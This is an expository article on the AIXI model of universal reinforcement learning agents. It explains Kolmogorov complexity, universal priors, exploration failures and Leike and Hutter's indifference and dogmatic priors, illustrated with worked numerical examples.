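# How the choice of prior determines the behavior and intelligence scores of universal agents

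## Universal agents and the priors they start from

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal intelligent agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to answer how an agent should act if it has unlimited computing power but knows nothing about the world. AIXI starts from a prior, which assigns an initial weight to every world that a computer program could simulate. It revises these weights as observations come in and takes the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged across the worlds by weight. Hutter (2012) wrote in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI could be called the most intelligent agent, judged by a measure of intelligence that uses the same kind of weights.

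There are infinitely many such priors, because the weight of a world depends on the length of the program that simulates it, and that length depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI follow almost any fixed behavior. Theorists already knew that a bad choice does only limited damage in prediction, a closely related problem.

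### Actions, percepts and policies

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each discrete time step t, the agent takes an action a_t, and the environment then returns a percept e_t, made up of an observation o_t and a reward r_t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and the data it sends over a network, whose observations are readings from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward may come from a human supervisor.

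The history h is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the agent's next action for every possible history, including histories that will never occur. An environment ν gives the probability of each possible percept for every history and next action. Percepts may depend on past actions but not on future ones. The theory also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that there are finitely many actions and percepts. Together with discounting, these assumptions guarantee that a best policy exists.

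Most work in reinforcement learning assumes more about the environment than AIXI does. In a Markov decision process, the field's standard model, the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next step, so the agent can forget the rest. Theorists often also assume that the agent can always get from any situation to any other. AIXI makes neither assumption. A detail from the first minute may matter a year later, and the environment may contain traps, parts that the agent cannot leave and in which high reward is no longer available.

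### Value

Over an endless future, the sum of rewards may be infinite, which leaves nothing to maximize. A discount function prevents this by giving the reward at step t a weight γ_t, with weights small enough that their sum is finite. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.9, rewards 44 or more steps ahead together carry less than 1 percent of the total weight. Setting the weights to 0 after some step m instead gives the agent a finite lifetime.

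The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h, is its expected discounted future reward:

V_ν^π(h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …]

Here E is the expectation when π acts in ν, and Γ_t is the sum of all weights from step t on. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal in ν if no other policy has a higher value after any history.

Take a box with two buttons and an agent that lives for two steps, with weights γ₁ = 1 and γ₂ = 1/2. If the agent presses the left button first, it gets a reward of 0.5 at once and 0.5 again in the second step, whatever it presses then. If it presses the right button first, it gets 0.2 at once, and in the second step it gets 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The two values are:

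- left first: (1 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.5
- right first: (1 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.9) / 1.5 ≈ 0.43

So the agent should press left. If we changed only the discounting, so that both steps counted equally, left would still be worth 0.5, but right would be worth (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55, and the agent should press right.

### Program length depends on the language

Unlike the agent in the example, which knew how the box worked, AIXI does not know its environment. It therefore needs a list of candidate environments and a weight for each, and it gets both from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with a fixed set of rules. A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine when given a suitable program, so choosing one amounts to choosing a programming language. The reference machine is the universal machine U used to measure the length of programs.

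The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length, in bits, of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a row of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. Both take a thousand digits to write out, but a one-line loop can print the 9s, while a program for the random number has to contain the number itself.

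Two invented languages show how much K can depend on the machine. The first, Plain, has ordinary commands for printing, counting and looping. Let s be a string of 1,000 coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, with no pattern in it. The shortest Plain program for s has to contain s, so it is about 1,000 bits long. In the second language, Rigged, the one-bit program "1" prints s, and any program that begins with 0 runs as a Plain program with that 0 removed. Rigged is universal, since it can do everything Plain can do. Yet K(s) is about 1,000 in Plain and 1 in Rigged.

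Rathmanner and Hutter point out that such a machine exists for any string. They liken it to a computer with a long arbitrary number wired into its hardware, and they regard it as a philosophical nuisance confined to deliberately pathological examples. What would make a reference machine "natural" is an open question with its own literature.

The distortion has a limit, however. Every Plain program runs in Rigged at the cost of one extra bit, so no string is more than one bit more complex in Rigged than in Plain. In the other direction, a programmer can write an interpreter for Rigged in Plain. The interpreter has to contain s, which makes it a little over 1,000 bits long, but with the interpreter in front, every Rigged program runs in Plain. Any two universal machines U and U′ can simulate each other in this way, so there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

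|K_U(x) − K_U′(x)| ≤ c

This is the invariance theorem. The constant is roughly the length of the longer of the two interpreters, so it depends on the two machines and not on x.

### The universal prior and the universal mixture

Environments have a complexity too: K(ν) is, in essence, the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities in ν. The standard universal prior gives each environment the weight

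w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Each additional bit in the shortest program for an environment ν halves its weight, 2^(−K(ν)), so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. This weight is also the probability that a series of coin tosses spells out that program. If no valid program is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most 1. Hutter and his colleagues see this prior as a combination of two old maxims. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the evidence by giving every computable environment some weight, and it follows Ockham's razor, which prefers simple explanations, by giving the most weight to environments with short programs.

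If an environment's complexity K differs by up to c bits between two machines, its prior weight differs by a factor of up to 2^c. An environment that displays the bits of s has a weight of about 2^(−1000) in Plain, which is too small to affect anything, and 1/2 in Rigged.

The agent's model of the world is the universal mixture ξ, the weighted average of all candidate environments:

ξ = Σ w(ν) ν

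That is, the probability in ξ of a series of percepts, given the agent's actions, is the sum over all environments of the weight of ν times the probability in ν. As the history h grows, the weights change by Bayes' rule, w(ν | h) = w(ν) ν(h) / ξ(h), where ν(h) is the probability in ν of the percepts in h, given the actions. Environments that made the actual percepts likely gain weight, and those that excluded them drop to zero. The value of a policy in the mixture is then the average of its values in the single environments, with the current weights:

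V_ξ^π(h) = Σ w(ν | h) V_ν^π(h)

The members of the class are semimeasures, which are like probability distributions except that the probabilities of all continuations of a string may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. The shortfall comes from programs that stop producing output. Leike and Hutter suggest interpreting it as the probability that the environment ends or that the agent dies.

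Proofs about AIXI seldom need the exact formula 2^(−K(ν)). Leike and Hutter count any assignment of weights as a universal prior if every environment in the class gets a positive weight and the weights sum to at most 1. One can therefore shrink all the weights by a common factor and give the freed weight to a single environment ρ. If ξ is a universal mixture whose weights are not too hard to compute, then qξ + q′ρ is also a universal mixture for any fractions q > 0 and q′ ≥ 0 with q + q′ ≤ 1. Rigged does something very similar with a programming language.

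### AIXI

AIXI is a policy that is optimal in the mixture ξ. After each history, it takes an action with the highest value in ξ. Finding that action would require considering every possible action, every percept that might follow, the best action after each percept, and so on into the future, taking the maximum value over actions and the average over percepts. If two actions tie for the highest value, AIXI may take either, so a single prior can have several AIXIs.

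The two buttons illustrate such an agent. Suppose both steps count equally and there are only two candidate environments. In ν₁ the box works as before. In ν₂ the left button works as before, but pressing right first yields nothing in either step. Pressing right first has a value of 0.55 in ν₁ and 0 in ν₂, while pressing left first has a value of 0.5 in both. With weights of 0.95 for ν₁ and 0.05 for ν₂, the value of pressing right first in the mixture is 0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 0.52, which is above 0.5, so the agent presses right. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, that value falls to 0.44, which is below 0.5, so the agent presses left.

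No computer can run AIXI, because its mixture contains infinitely many programs and there is no general way to find out which of them will ever produce another percept. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI as originally defined is not even limit computable. A function is limit computable if a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. One reason AIXI falls short is that it is hard to establish that two actions are equally good, although it is easy to choose between them when they are. An agent that accepts a value within some small ε of the best, under a slightly altered definition of value, is limit computable. Practical approximations restrict the class of environments much further, and by Hutter's account one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker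 without being told the rules. AIXI serves as an ideal against which to compare such systems, so it matters whether it is well defined.

### Why prediction tolerates a bad machine

AIXI extends a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor uses the same kind of mixture, but without actions. Given the beginning of a sequence of bits, it predicts the next one, for example by choosing the bit with the higher probability in ξ.

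If a deterministic program generates the sequence, and the shortest such program has length K, then the predictor makes at most K errors. The true sequence has weight 2^(−K) in the mixture ξ, so the probability under ξ of the sequence so far never falls below 2^(−K), however long it runs. Whenever the predictor errs, the bit that came up had a probability of at most 1/2, so each error at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. After N errors that probability is at most 2^(−N), so N cannot exceed K.

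In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter proved that Solomonoff's predictor makes finitely many errors on any computable sequence. Leike states a slightly looser bound of about 1.4 times the length of any program that generates the sequence. Hutter's result is part of a more general theorem that also covers random sequences, on which even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes. If that predictor makes E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most about H + √(2EH) more on average, where H is roughly 0.69 times the complexity of the true distribution. If E is 10,000 and the complexity is 100 bits, the bound is about 1,250 extra errors.

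By the invariance theorem, a change of reference machine alters K by at most c, so it adds at most a constant number of errors to the bound. Suppose, for example, that the true sequence is all zeros and the prior is deliberately misleading. It gives slightly more than half of its weight to a sequence that begins with 1, slightly more than half of the rest to one that begins with 01, slightly more than half of what then remains to one that begins with 001, and so on for 1,000 places. It spreads the tiny remainder over all sequences as Plain would. The predictor wrongly guesses 1 for the first 1,000 places, but each error rules out the sequence that caused it. After the thousandth error, the predictor does about as well as if it had started from Plain.

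A bound of 1,000 errors guarantees nothing for a predictor that only has to guess 500 bits. Leike notes that the constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds on all machines. Only long-run guarantees hold for every choice of machine.

### What an agent does not get to see

The misleading prior did limited harm because the predictor kept seeing zeros. A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, so it eventually sees evidence against any false belief about the next symbol. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike explains that an agent with a universal prior learns to estimate the value of its own policy correctly, but in general it does not learn the value of actions it never tries.

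The agent described earlier gives weight 0.8 to ν₁ and 0.2 to ν₂. If ν₁ is the true environment, the right button is better, but the agent presses left twice and gets 0.5 each time. Both environments gave these rewards probability 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the weights unchanged. The agent predicted every reward correctly and still chose the worse button. A longer life would give it more reason to test the right button, because it could use what it learned for many steps afterward. Bayesian agents do explore when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss, but they calculate that gain from the prior.

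## What had been proved about AIXI before 2015

AIXI's prior determines how much it explores, so AIXI may settle for a worse action and never learn that another was better. When Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, nobody knew how serious this problem was for an agent that considers every computable environment. Over the next thirteen years, theorists proved several guarantees for AIXI, but they also proved that under every universal prior there is some environment in which AIXI forever gets less reward than it could.

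### Learning to predict its own rewards

Hutter's first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, carries Solomonoff's results on prediction over to environments with actions. They rest on an inequality that holds for every environment ν in the class and every history h:

ξ(h) ≥ w(ν) ν(h)

As in prediction, this is true because ξ(h) is a sum of such terms, one for each environment, and no term is negative. Let μ be the true environment.

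The consequence is easiest to see when μ and the agent's policy π are both deterministic. Only one history can then occur, and h_t denotes its first t steps.

1. The true probability μ(h_t) is always 1, so ξ(h_t) never falls below w(μ).
2. As the history grows, ξ(h_t) can only fall or stay the same, so it levels off at some limit L, which is at least w(μ) and therefore above zero.
3. After t steps, the agent gives the whole of its actual future the probability L / ξ(h_t), and this fraction approaches 1.

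The agent thus becomes almost certain of what will happen if it continues to follow π, and its estimate of the value of π approaches the true value:

V_ξ^π(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t) → 0

This result, called on-policy convergence, also holds in random environments with probability 1. Leike and Hutter credit the result for AIXI to Hutter's 2005 book and note that the total number of prediction errors is small, as it is for Solomonoff's predictor.

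The proof works for any sequence of actions, and Hutter remarked in 2000 that the actions are "pure spectators" in it. For the same reason, on-policy convergence does not help an agent choose between actions.

### No rival that does better everywhere

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) compared AIXI with other policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

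AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every environment has a positive weight, so such an agent would have a higher weighted average over all environments than AIXI. But AIXI has the highest weighted average by definition, so no such agent exists.

The proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal requires only that the weights be positive, so it covers an AIXI built on the language Rigged as well as one built on Plain. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but it is a very weak condition. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments.

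Hutter also proved a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. For every policy π,

Σ w(ν) [V_ν^AIXI − V_ν^π] ≥ 0

where V_ν^AIXI is the value of AIXI in ν. In other words, AIXI has the best average over the prior. The left side is simply AIXI's value in the mixture minus that of π, so it cannot be negative.

This limits what a rival can gain. Suppose a rival gets 0.01 less than AIXI in one environment and does at least as well in all others. In an environment whose shortest program is five bits longer than the first's, and whose weight is therefore 32 times smaller, the rival can gain at most 0.32. In one whose shortest program is five bits shorter, it can gain at most about 0.0003. AIXI is thus harder to beat in simple environments than in complex ones. But this comparison uses AIXI's own weights, and an agent built on a different reference machine has the best average by its own weights.

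### Doing as well as an agent that knows the truth

Neither kind of Pareto optimality ensures that AIXI ever does well in the true environment μ. The right standard for that is V_μ^*(h), the highest value that any policy can achieve in μ after the history h. An agent that knew μ from the start would achieve this value.

Hutter calls policies self-optimizing in a class of environments if their value approaches the best achievable value in every environment in the class. His self-optimizing theorem shows that if a class admits self-optimizing policies, then an agent that is optimal in a mixture over the class is also self-optimizing. The theorem requires no other assumption about the class.

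To see why, write ξ for the mixture, π_ξ for the agent that is optimal in it, and π_t for a policy that is nearly optimal from step t on in every environment of the class. Then, after the history h_t,

w(μ | h_t) [V_μ^* − V_μ^{π_ξ}] ≤ Σ w(ν | h_t) [V_ν^* − V_ν^{π_ξ}] ≤ Σ w(ν | h_t) [V_ν^* − V_ν^{π_t}] → 0

- The first inequality holds because the left side is one term of the sum and no term is negative.
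- The second holds because π_ξ has the highest average value, and hence the smallest average shortfall.
- The last sum goes to zero because each π_t is nearly optimal in every environment.

With probability 1, the weight of the true environment, w(μ | h_t), does not shrink to zero, so the shortfall of π_ξ in that environment must shrink to zero.

Hutter applied the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state again and again, so no mistake is permanent. A simple learner does well in all of them. It acts at random for a while, estimates how the environment works, and then acts on the estimate. If it runs for m steps and explores for about m^(2/3) of them, its average reward per step falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to m^(−1/3). In a run of a million steps, it would explore for about 10,000, or 1 percent.

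If the agent discounts its rewards, the theorem requires its effective horizon, the number of steps that carry most of the remaining weight, to grow without limit. Weighting the reward at step t by 1/t² has this effect, and any fixed period of exploration then becomes a negligible part of the horizon. Under geometric discounting the horizon stays constant, so the theorem does not apply.

### An agent that gives up on the better arm

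An example shows what can happen when an agent's patience does not grow. The agent chooses between a left arm, which always gives a reward of 0.5, and a right arm, which gives either 1 or 0 on each try. It has never tried the right arm. It assigns probability 0.2 to the right arm being good, which means it yields 1 nine times out of ten, and 0.8 to it being bad, which means it yields 1 one time out of ten. It therefore expects 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 per try from the right arm, about half the left arm's reward. In fact the right arm is good and yields 0.9 on average. The agent discounts geometrically, with each weight 0.9 times the one before, so the next reward carries a tenth of the remaining weight.

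The agent should try the right arm at least once. One possible plan is to try it, stay with it forever if it pays 1, and otherwise go left forever. The first try pays 1 with probability 0.26. That would raise the probability of a good arm to 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69, and the expected payment to about 0.65 per try. The value of the plan is

0.1 × 0.26 + 0.9 × (0.26 × 0.65 + 0.74 × 0.5) ≈ 0.51

which is slightly more than the 0.5 from going left at once.

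Now suppose that the first try pays 0, which happens one time in ten with a good arm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a good arm drops to 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 0.027. To see whether a second try is worthwhile, assume generously that it would reveal the whole truth about the arm. The try itself would pay about 0.12 on average. Afterward the agent would get 0.9 per step if the arm were good, and 0.5 from the left arm if it were not. The value would be

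0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × (0.027 × 0.9 + 0.973 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47

Even on this generous assumption, a second try is worth less than 0.5, so the agent goes left. Going left provides no evidence about the right arm, so the agent faces the same choice with the same beliefs at every later step. It goes left forever and never learns that the right arm yields a reward of 0.9.

Each 1 from the right arm multiplies the odds that the arm is good by 9, and each 0 divides them by 9, so the agent gives up on the arm as soon as it has seen more zeros than ones. If the arm is good, the chance of this ever happening is 1/9. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, gives up only when the zeros lead by two, which has a chance of 1/81. Greater patience makes the mistake rarer, but the mistake remains possible at any constant level of patience. With weights of 1/t², trying the arm again would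 at some point become worthwhile, and by Hutter's theorem the agent would end up acting almost optimally.

### Why the theorem does not cover all computable environments

AIXI's class includes many environments that are not ergodic, and no policies meet the condition of the self-optimizing theorem for this class. For example, suppose an agent has only ever pressed the left of two buttons, for a reward of 0.5 each time. Two computable environments fit this history equally well. In one, the first press of the right button leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and in the other it leads to hell, where every reward is 0. The best policy is to press right at once in the first environment and never to press right in the second. No single policy is nearly optimal in both, however long the agent has pressed left.

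Hutter knew in 2002 that some classes admit no self-optimizing policies. Leike writes that the theorem caused great confusion because the 2005 book does not state very explicitly which policy produces the history. AIXI can learn to act almost optimally from a history produced by another policy that has explored enough, but it may never produce such a history on its own.

### AIXI stops exploring

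Orseau proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) that this can happen. The result holds for any fixed prior and for agents with an infinite horizon. Leike gives a short version of the proof.

In the environment μ, the agent can stay or explore. Staying gives a reward of 0.5. If the agent starts to explore at step t, it receives zero reward for a long stretch and then returns to the start. The stretch is so long that the rewards after it carry at most a fraction 1/t of the remaining weight.

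1. Suppose that AIXI explores infinitely often in μ. Whenever it starts to explore at some step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t.
2. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's own estimate of this value must then approach zero at those steps as well.
3. But the estimate cannot approach zero. AIXI could always stay, and in μ this is worth 0.5. The environment μ predicts every percept with certainty, so its weight never falls below the initial w(μ), and the best value in the mixture is always at least 0.5 × w(μ).
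4. AIXI therefore explores only finitely often, and after some step t₀ it always stays.
5. Now let ν be an environment that is identical to μ up to step t₀, but in which exploring pays 1 per step from then on. AIXI receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it acts in the same way. It gets 0.5 per step forever, although 1 is available.

The agent with the two arms would have recovered if its horizon had grown. AIXI does not recover here, because the reward it would give up by exploring grows along with its horizon. Every universal prior has such an environment, although t₀, and therefore ν, depends on the prior.

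Lattimore and Hutter found the result somewhat surprising, since researchers usually assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration against reward in a principled way. Orseau named the phenomenon the good enough effect: at some point the agent judges its current policy good enough and expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. The journal version of Orseau's paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), describes AIXI's behavior as sometimes suboptimal but "still the most rational one", since AIXI maximizes its expected reward given its beliefs. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) had already proposed a different kind of agent, whose only goal is to explore its world.

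### Two definitions of success in the long run

Orseau's proof left open whether some other agent could succeed where AIXI fails. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave two precise meanings to success in the long run. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every environment μ in the class,

V_μ^*(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall vanishes on average over time:

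(1/n) Σ_{t=1}^{n} [V_μ^*(h_t) − V_μ^π(h_t)] → 0 as n → ∞

In both formulas, h_t is the history that π itself produces in μ. This makes the task easier than self-optimization, which Lattimore and Hutter define as convergence on every history.

Suppose a policy falls short by 0.5 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and is optimal at all other steps. After 1,024 steps it has fallen short 11 times, and its average shortfall is about 0.005. This average goes to zero, so the policy meets the weak definition in that environment but not the strong one. Hutter had conjectured in the book that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau's theorem refutes the conjecture, because the average shortfall cannot go to zero if AIXI falls short by 0.5 at every step after t₀.

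Both definitions compare π only with what is still possible after h_t. If an agent walks into hell at step 5, no policy can do better from step 6 on, so the agent counts as optimal. This seemed unavoidable to Lattimore and Hutter for any learner in environments with traps.

### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount function is computable, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Their proof adapts to each policy. The steps below use geometric discounting with a factor of 0.9, so the next three rewards carry about 27 percent of the remaining weight and all later rewards carry about 73 percent.

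1. Suppose that π is strongly asymptotically optimal. In the environment μ, the left button always pays 0.5 and the right button always pays 0, so the value of π must approach 0.5.
2. Whenever π is about to press right three times in a row, its value is at most 0.73 × 0.5 ≈ 0.36. This can happen only finitely often, so there is a step T after which π never presses right three times in a row.
3. Let ν be identical to μ up to step T. After that, three presses of the right button in a row unlock it, and it pays 1 from then on.
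4. In ν, π sees what it would see in μ and acts in the same way. It never unlocks the button, and its value never exceeds 0.5.
5. A policy that always presses right would have a value of at least 0.73. After step T, π therefore always falls short by more than 0.2, which contradicts the assumption.

For other discount functions, a stretch that carries just over a quarter of the remaining weight replaces the three presses. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the idea behind the proof is that a strongly optimal agent must in effect stop exploring at some point, and the environment can change after that.

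Leike points out that the theorem holds only for deterministic policies. A policy that tosses coins can avoid step 2 because its value is an average over future tosses. Suppose it presses right with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. Its value in μ then approaches 0.5. The chance of three such presses in a row is about 1/t, which shrinks slowly enough that they happen infinitely often with probability 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, later proved that a policy with added random exploration can be strongly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 if its horizon is bounded.

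No computable deterministic policy satisfies even the weak definition. For any such policy, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. The policy always gets 0 in this environment, although choosing differently would give it 1 at every step. This argument does not apply to AIXI, which is not computable.

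Even with unlimited computing power, a very patient agent cannot make its average shortfall vanish in every environment. Lattimore and Hutter considered discount weights of 1/(t(t+1)), for which half of the remaining weight at step t lies beyond step 2t. They constructed an environment in which an agent can discover a better reward only by exploring from some step t to step 2t. An agent that keeps doing this spends a fixed share of its time exploring, so its average shortfall does not vanish, while an agent that eventually stops misses the better reward. Under geometric discounting, much shorter bursts of exploration are enough, and Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly asymptotically optimal policy that uses them.

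### The view on the eve of 2015

None of these negative results depended on the choice of reference machine. Orseau's theorem holds for every universal prior, and Lattimore and Hutter's holds for every deterministic policy, including those that don't use a prior. A natural conclusion was that AIXI explores too little, as any agent of its kind would, and that nothing was wrong with its prior.

Hutter never treated the choice of machine as a serious problem. In 2000 he wrote that AIXI depends on it only "slightly", because changing the machine changes program lengths by at most an additive constant. The only choice he considered non-trivial was how far ahead the agent should look. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he described AIXI as a theory without parameters and argued that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In 2012, after Orseau's result, he still argued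 that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and probably better than any other unbiased agent.

Before 2015, nobody had proved or ruled out an invariance theorem for AIXI. In prediction, changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors, and readers who knew this could expect something similar for actions, which would make AIXI the best general agent up to a constant. Some comments on the LessWrong post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, which discusses the 2015 result, show how the result upset this expectation. One reader had hoped that AIXI could escape the "no free lunch" theorems, by which an algorithm that does well on some problems must do worse on the rest. Another called the idea that complexity is independent of language up to a constant "a massive cop-out".

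## How a bad universal prior controls what AIXI does

In 2015, Leike and Hutter used bad universal priors to show that no invariance theorem for AIXI can exist. The indifference prior makes every action look equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a policy the designer chose for as long as AIXI expects more than a tiny amount of reward from that policy.

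Leike and Hutter choose a behavior and look for a prior that makes AIXI behave that way, whereas Orseau had earlier started from an arbitrary prior and looked for an environment in which AIXI fails.

### How little "universal" requires

The dogmatic prior rests on the mixing lemma, by which a universal mixture ξ stays universal when one blends it with any environment ρ in the class:

ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

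Every environment keeps q times its old weight, and ρ gets q′ on top of that.

Suppose that in ρ the left button gives reward 1 on odd steps and the right button gives reward 1 on even steps, and that ρ has weight one millionth in ξ. With q = 0.001 and q′ = 0.999, its weight in ξ′ is just over 0.999, and every other environment keeps a thousandth of its weight in ξ. ξ′ is still universal, because universality requires only that every environment in the class have nonzero weight. A false environment can therefore have any weight below 1, leaving the true one with an arbitrarily small weight.

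For a predictor this hardly matters, since a thousandfold cut in the weight of the truth adds at most ten errors to the bound.

The class of environments also contains ξ itself, so ρ can be built from ξ, as it is in the dogmatic prior.

### The indifference prior

The indifference prior is for agents with a finite lifetime of m steps. Leike and Hutter construct it by changing the reference machine.

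Assume that there are two actions, left and right, and write them as 0 and 1. The operation XOR compares two bits and returns 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Combining an action with a key bit of 1 therefore swaps left and right, and combining it with a key bit of 0 changes nothing. Let U be an ordinary universal machine. The new machine U′ treats the first m bits of every program as a key s and runs the rest of the program, p, on U. But it does not pass on the agent's actions a as they are:

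U′(s p, a) = U(p, a XOR s)

After step m the key has run out, and U′ passes on the actions unchanged.

Each program p for U thus turns into 2^m programs for U′, one for each key, and all of them have the same weight. Take a lifetime of two steps and a program p that pays 1 for pressing left in the first step and 1 for pressing right in the second. On U′ it has four versions:

| Key | Button that pays in step 1 | Button that pays in step 2 |
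|---|---|---|
| 00 | left | right |
| 01 | left | left |
| 10 | right | right |
| 11 | right | left |

Each button gives a reward of 1 on the first step in two of the four versions. Suppose the agent presses left and gets 1. The key must then be 00 or 01. These two keys reward different buttons on the second step, so each button again has an even chance of giving 1. Knowing the first bit of the key doesn't help the agent guess the second.

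The same thing happens with all programs at once. The probability of the percepts e under the new mixture is

ξ′(e | a) = 2^(−m) Σ_s ξ(e | a XOR s)

where the sum runs over all keys of m bits. As s goes through all keys, a XOR s goes through all possible sequences of m actions, each exactly once. The sum is therefore the same for every a, so the first m percepts do not depend on the first m actions. Rewards after step m have no weight. Every policy has the same value, every policy is optimal, and what AIXI does depends entirely on how it breaks ties. An AIXI that always takes the first of several equally good actions would press left all its life.

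Cryptographers call this operation the one-time pad, in which a random key completely hides a message of the same length. With more than two actions, modular addition can replace XOR.

Leike and Hutter call the choice of U′ unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than m bits, where m is the agent's lifetime in steps, so for an agent that lives a million steps, even the simplest environment needs a program of more than a million bits. The machine also depends on m. If the agent lives longer than m steps and the machine stays the same, actions after step m have their normal effects and the proof no longer works.

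### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior requires neither a finite lifetime nor a machine without short programs. Let π be any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, let ξ be any universal mixture, and let ε be any positive number. Leike and Hutter proved that there is a universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and the value of continuing to follow it, according to ξ, is above ε.

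The proof uses an environment ν that works like this:

- As long as the agent has taken only actions that π prescribes, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does.
- From the first departure on, ν returns an empty observation and a reward of 0, forever.

This environment belongs to the class because ξ does and because a program can compute what π prescribes. By the mixing lemma,

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

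is a universal mixture. The two fractions add up to less than 1, which the definition allows.

Now let h be a history in which the agent has always obeyed. Then ν(h) = ξ(h), and Bayes' rule gives ν the weight

w(ν | h) = ½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε)

The probability of the history cancels out, so the weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) however long the agent runs and whatever it sees. The misleading prior for prediction lost its influence because each wrong guess ruled out one of its false sequences. Here the false environment ν makes exactly the same predictions as the ordinary mixture ξ for everything the obedient agent will ever observe. Its predictions also change with the history just as those of ξ do, so an agent that always presses left can learn everything about the left button without changing the weight of ν.

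The values of the two options follow directly. If the agent obeys π forever, it expects the same rewards in ν as in ξ, so the value of obeying under ξ′ is simply the value under ξ, which is above ε by assumption. If it takes any other action, it gets 0 in ν. In ξ it gets at most 1, the highest possible value. The value of departing is therefore at most

1/(1 + ε) × 0 + ε/(1 + ε) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. Obeying is strictly better.

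Take ε = 1/1024, and suppose that the agent expects a value of 0.3 from obeying. The weight of ν is 1024/1025, or about 0.999. The value of obeying is

1024/1025 × 0.3 + 1/1025 × 0.3 = 0.3

If another action led to heaven with certainty under ξ, its value under ξ′ would be 1/1025, or slightly less than 0.001. Under ξ′, obeying is about 300 times as valuable as the best possible outcome of disobeying.

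Leike later reworked the proof for classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture. In this version, each environment has a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The ordinary mixture keeps a weight of ε, and the copies share the remaining 1 − ε. The value of deviating from π is then at most ε, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

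### When the agent breaks out

The theorem does not apply once the value of obeying has dropped to ε or below. Leike and Hutter explain that the agent then has little to lose. Suppose the value of obeying in the example falls to 0.0001, while another action has a value of 0.9 under ξ. Under ξ′ that action has a value of 0.9/1025 ≈ 0.0009, so risking hell is now the better choice.

The condition concerns future reward, as estimated by ξ. An agent that has received no reward for a thousand steps will still follow π if ξ gives enough weight to environments in which following π eventually brings reward. By on-policy convergence, the estimate approaches the true value in the long run. If following π brings no reward from some point on, the estimate therefore approaches zero and eventually falls below ε.

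Could the estimate fall below ε even though π really pays well? In the short run it could, after a series of misleading percepts. But a designer who knows roughly what the agent will face can prevent this by choosing a smaller ε. Let the true environment μ be deterministic, and let the true value of obeying never fall below some number c. As in Orseau's proof, the weight of μ then never falls below its initial value w(μ). The value of π in ξ is an average that includes μ, so

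V_ξ^π(h) ≥ w(μ) × c

at every step. If ε is smaller than w(μ) × c, the agent obeys forever. For an environment that takes 20 bits to describe and a value of at least 0.3, an ε of 2^(−22) is small enough.

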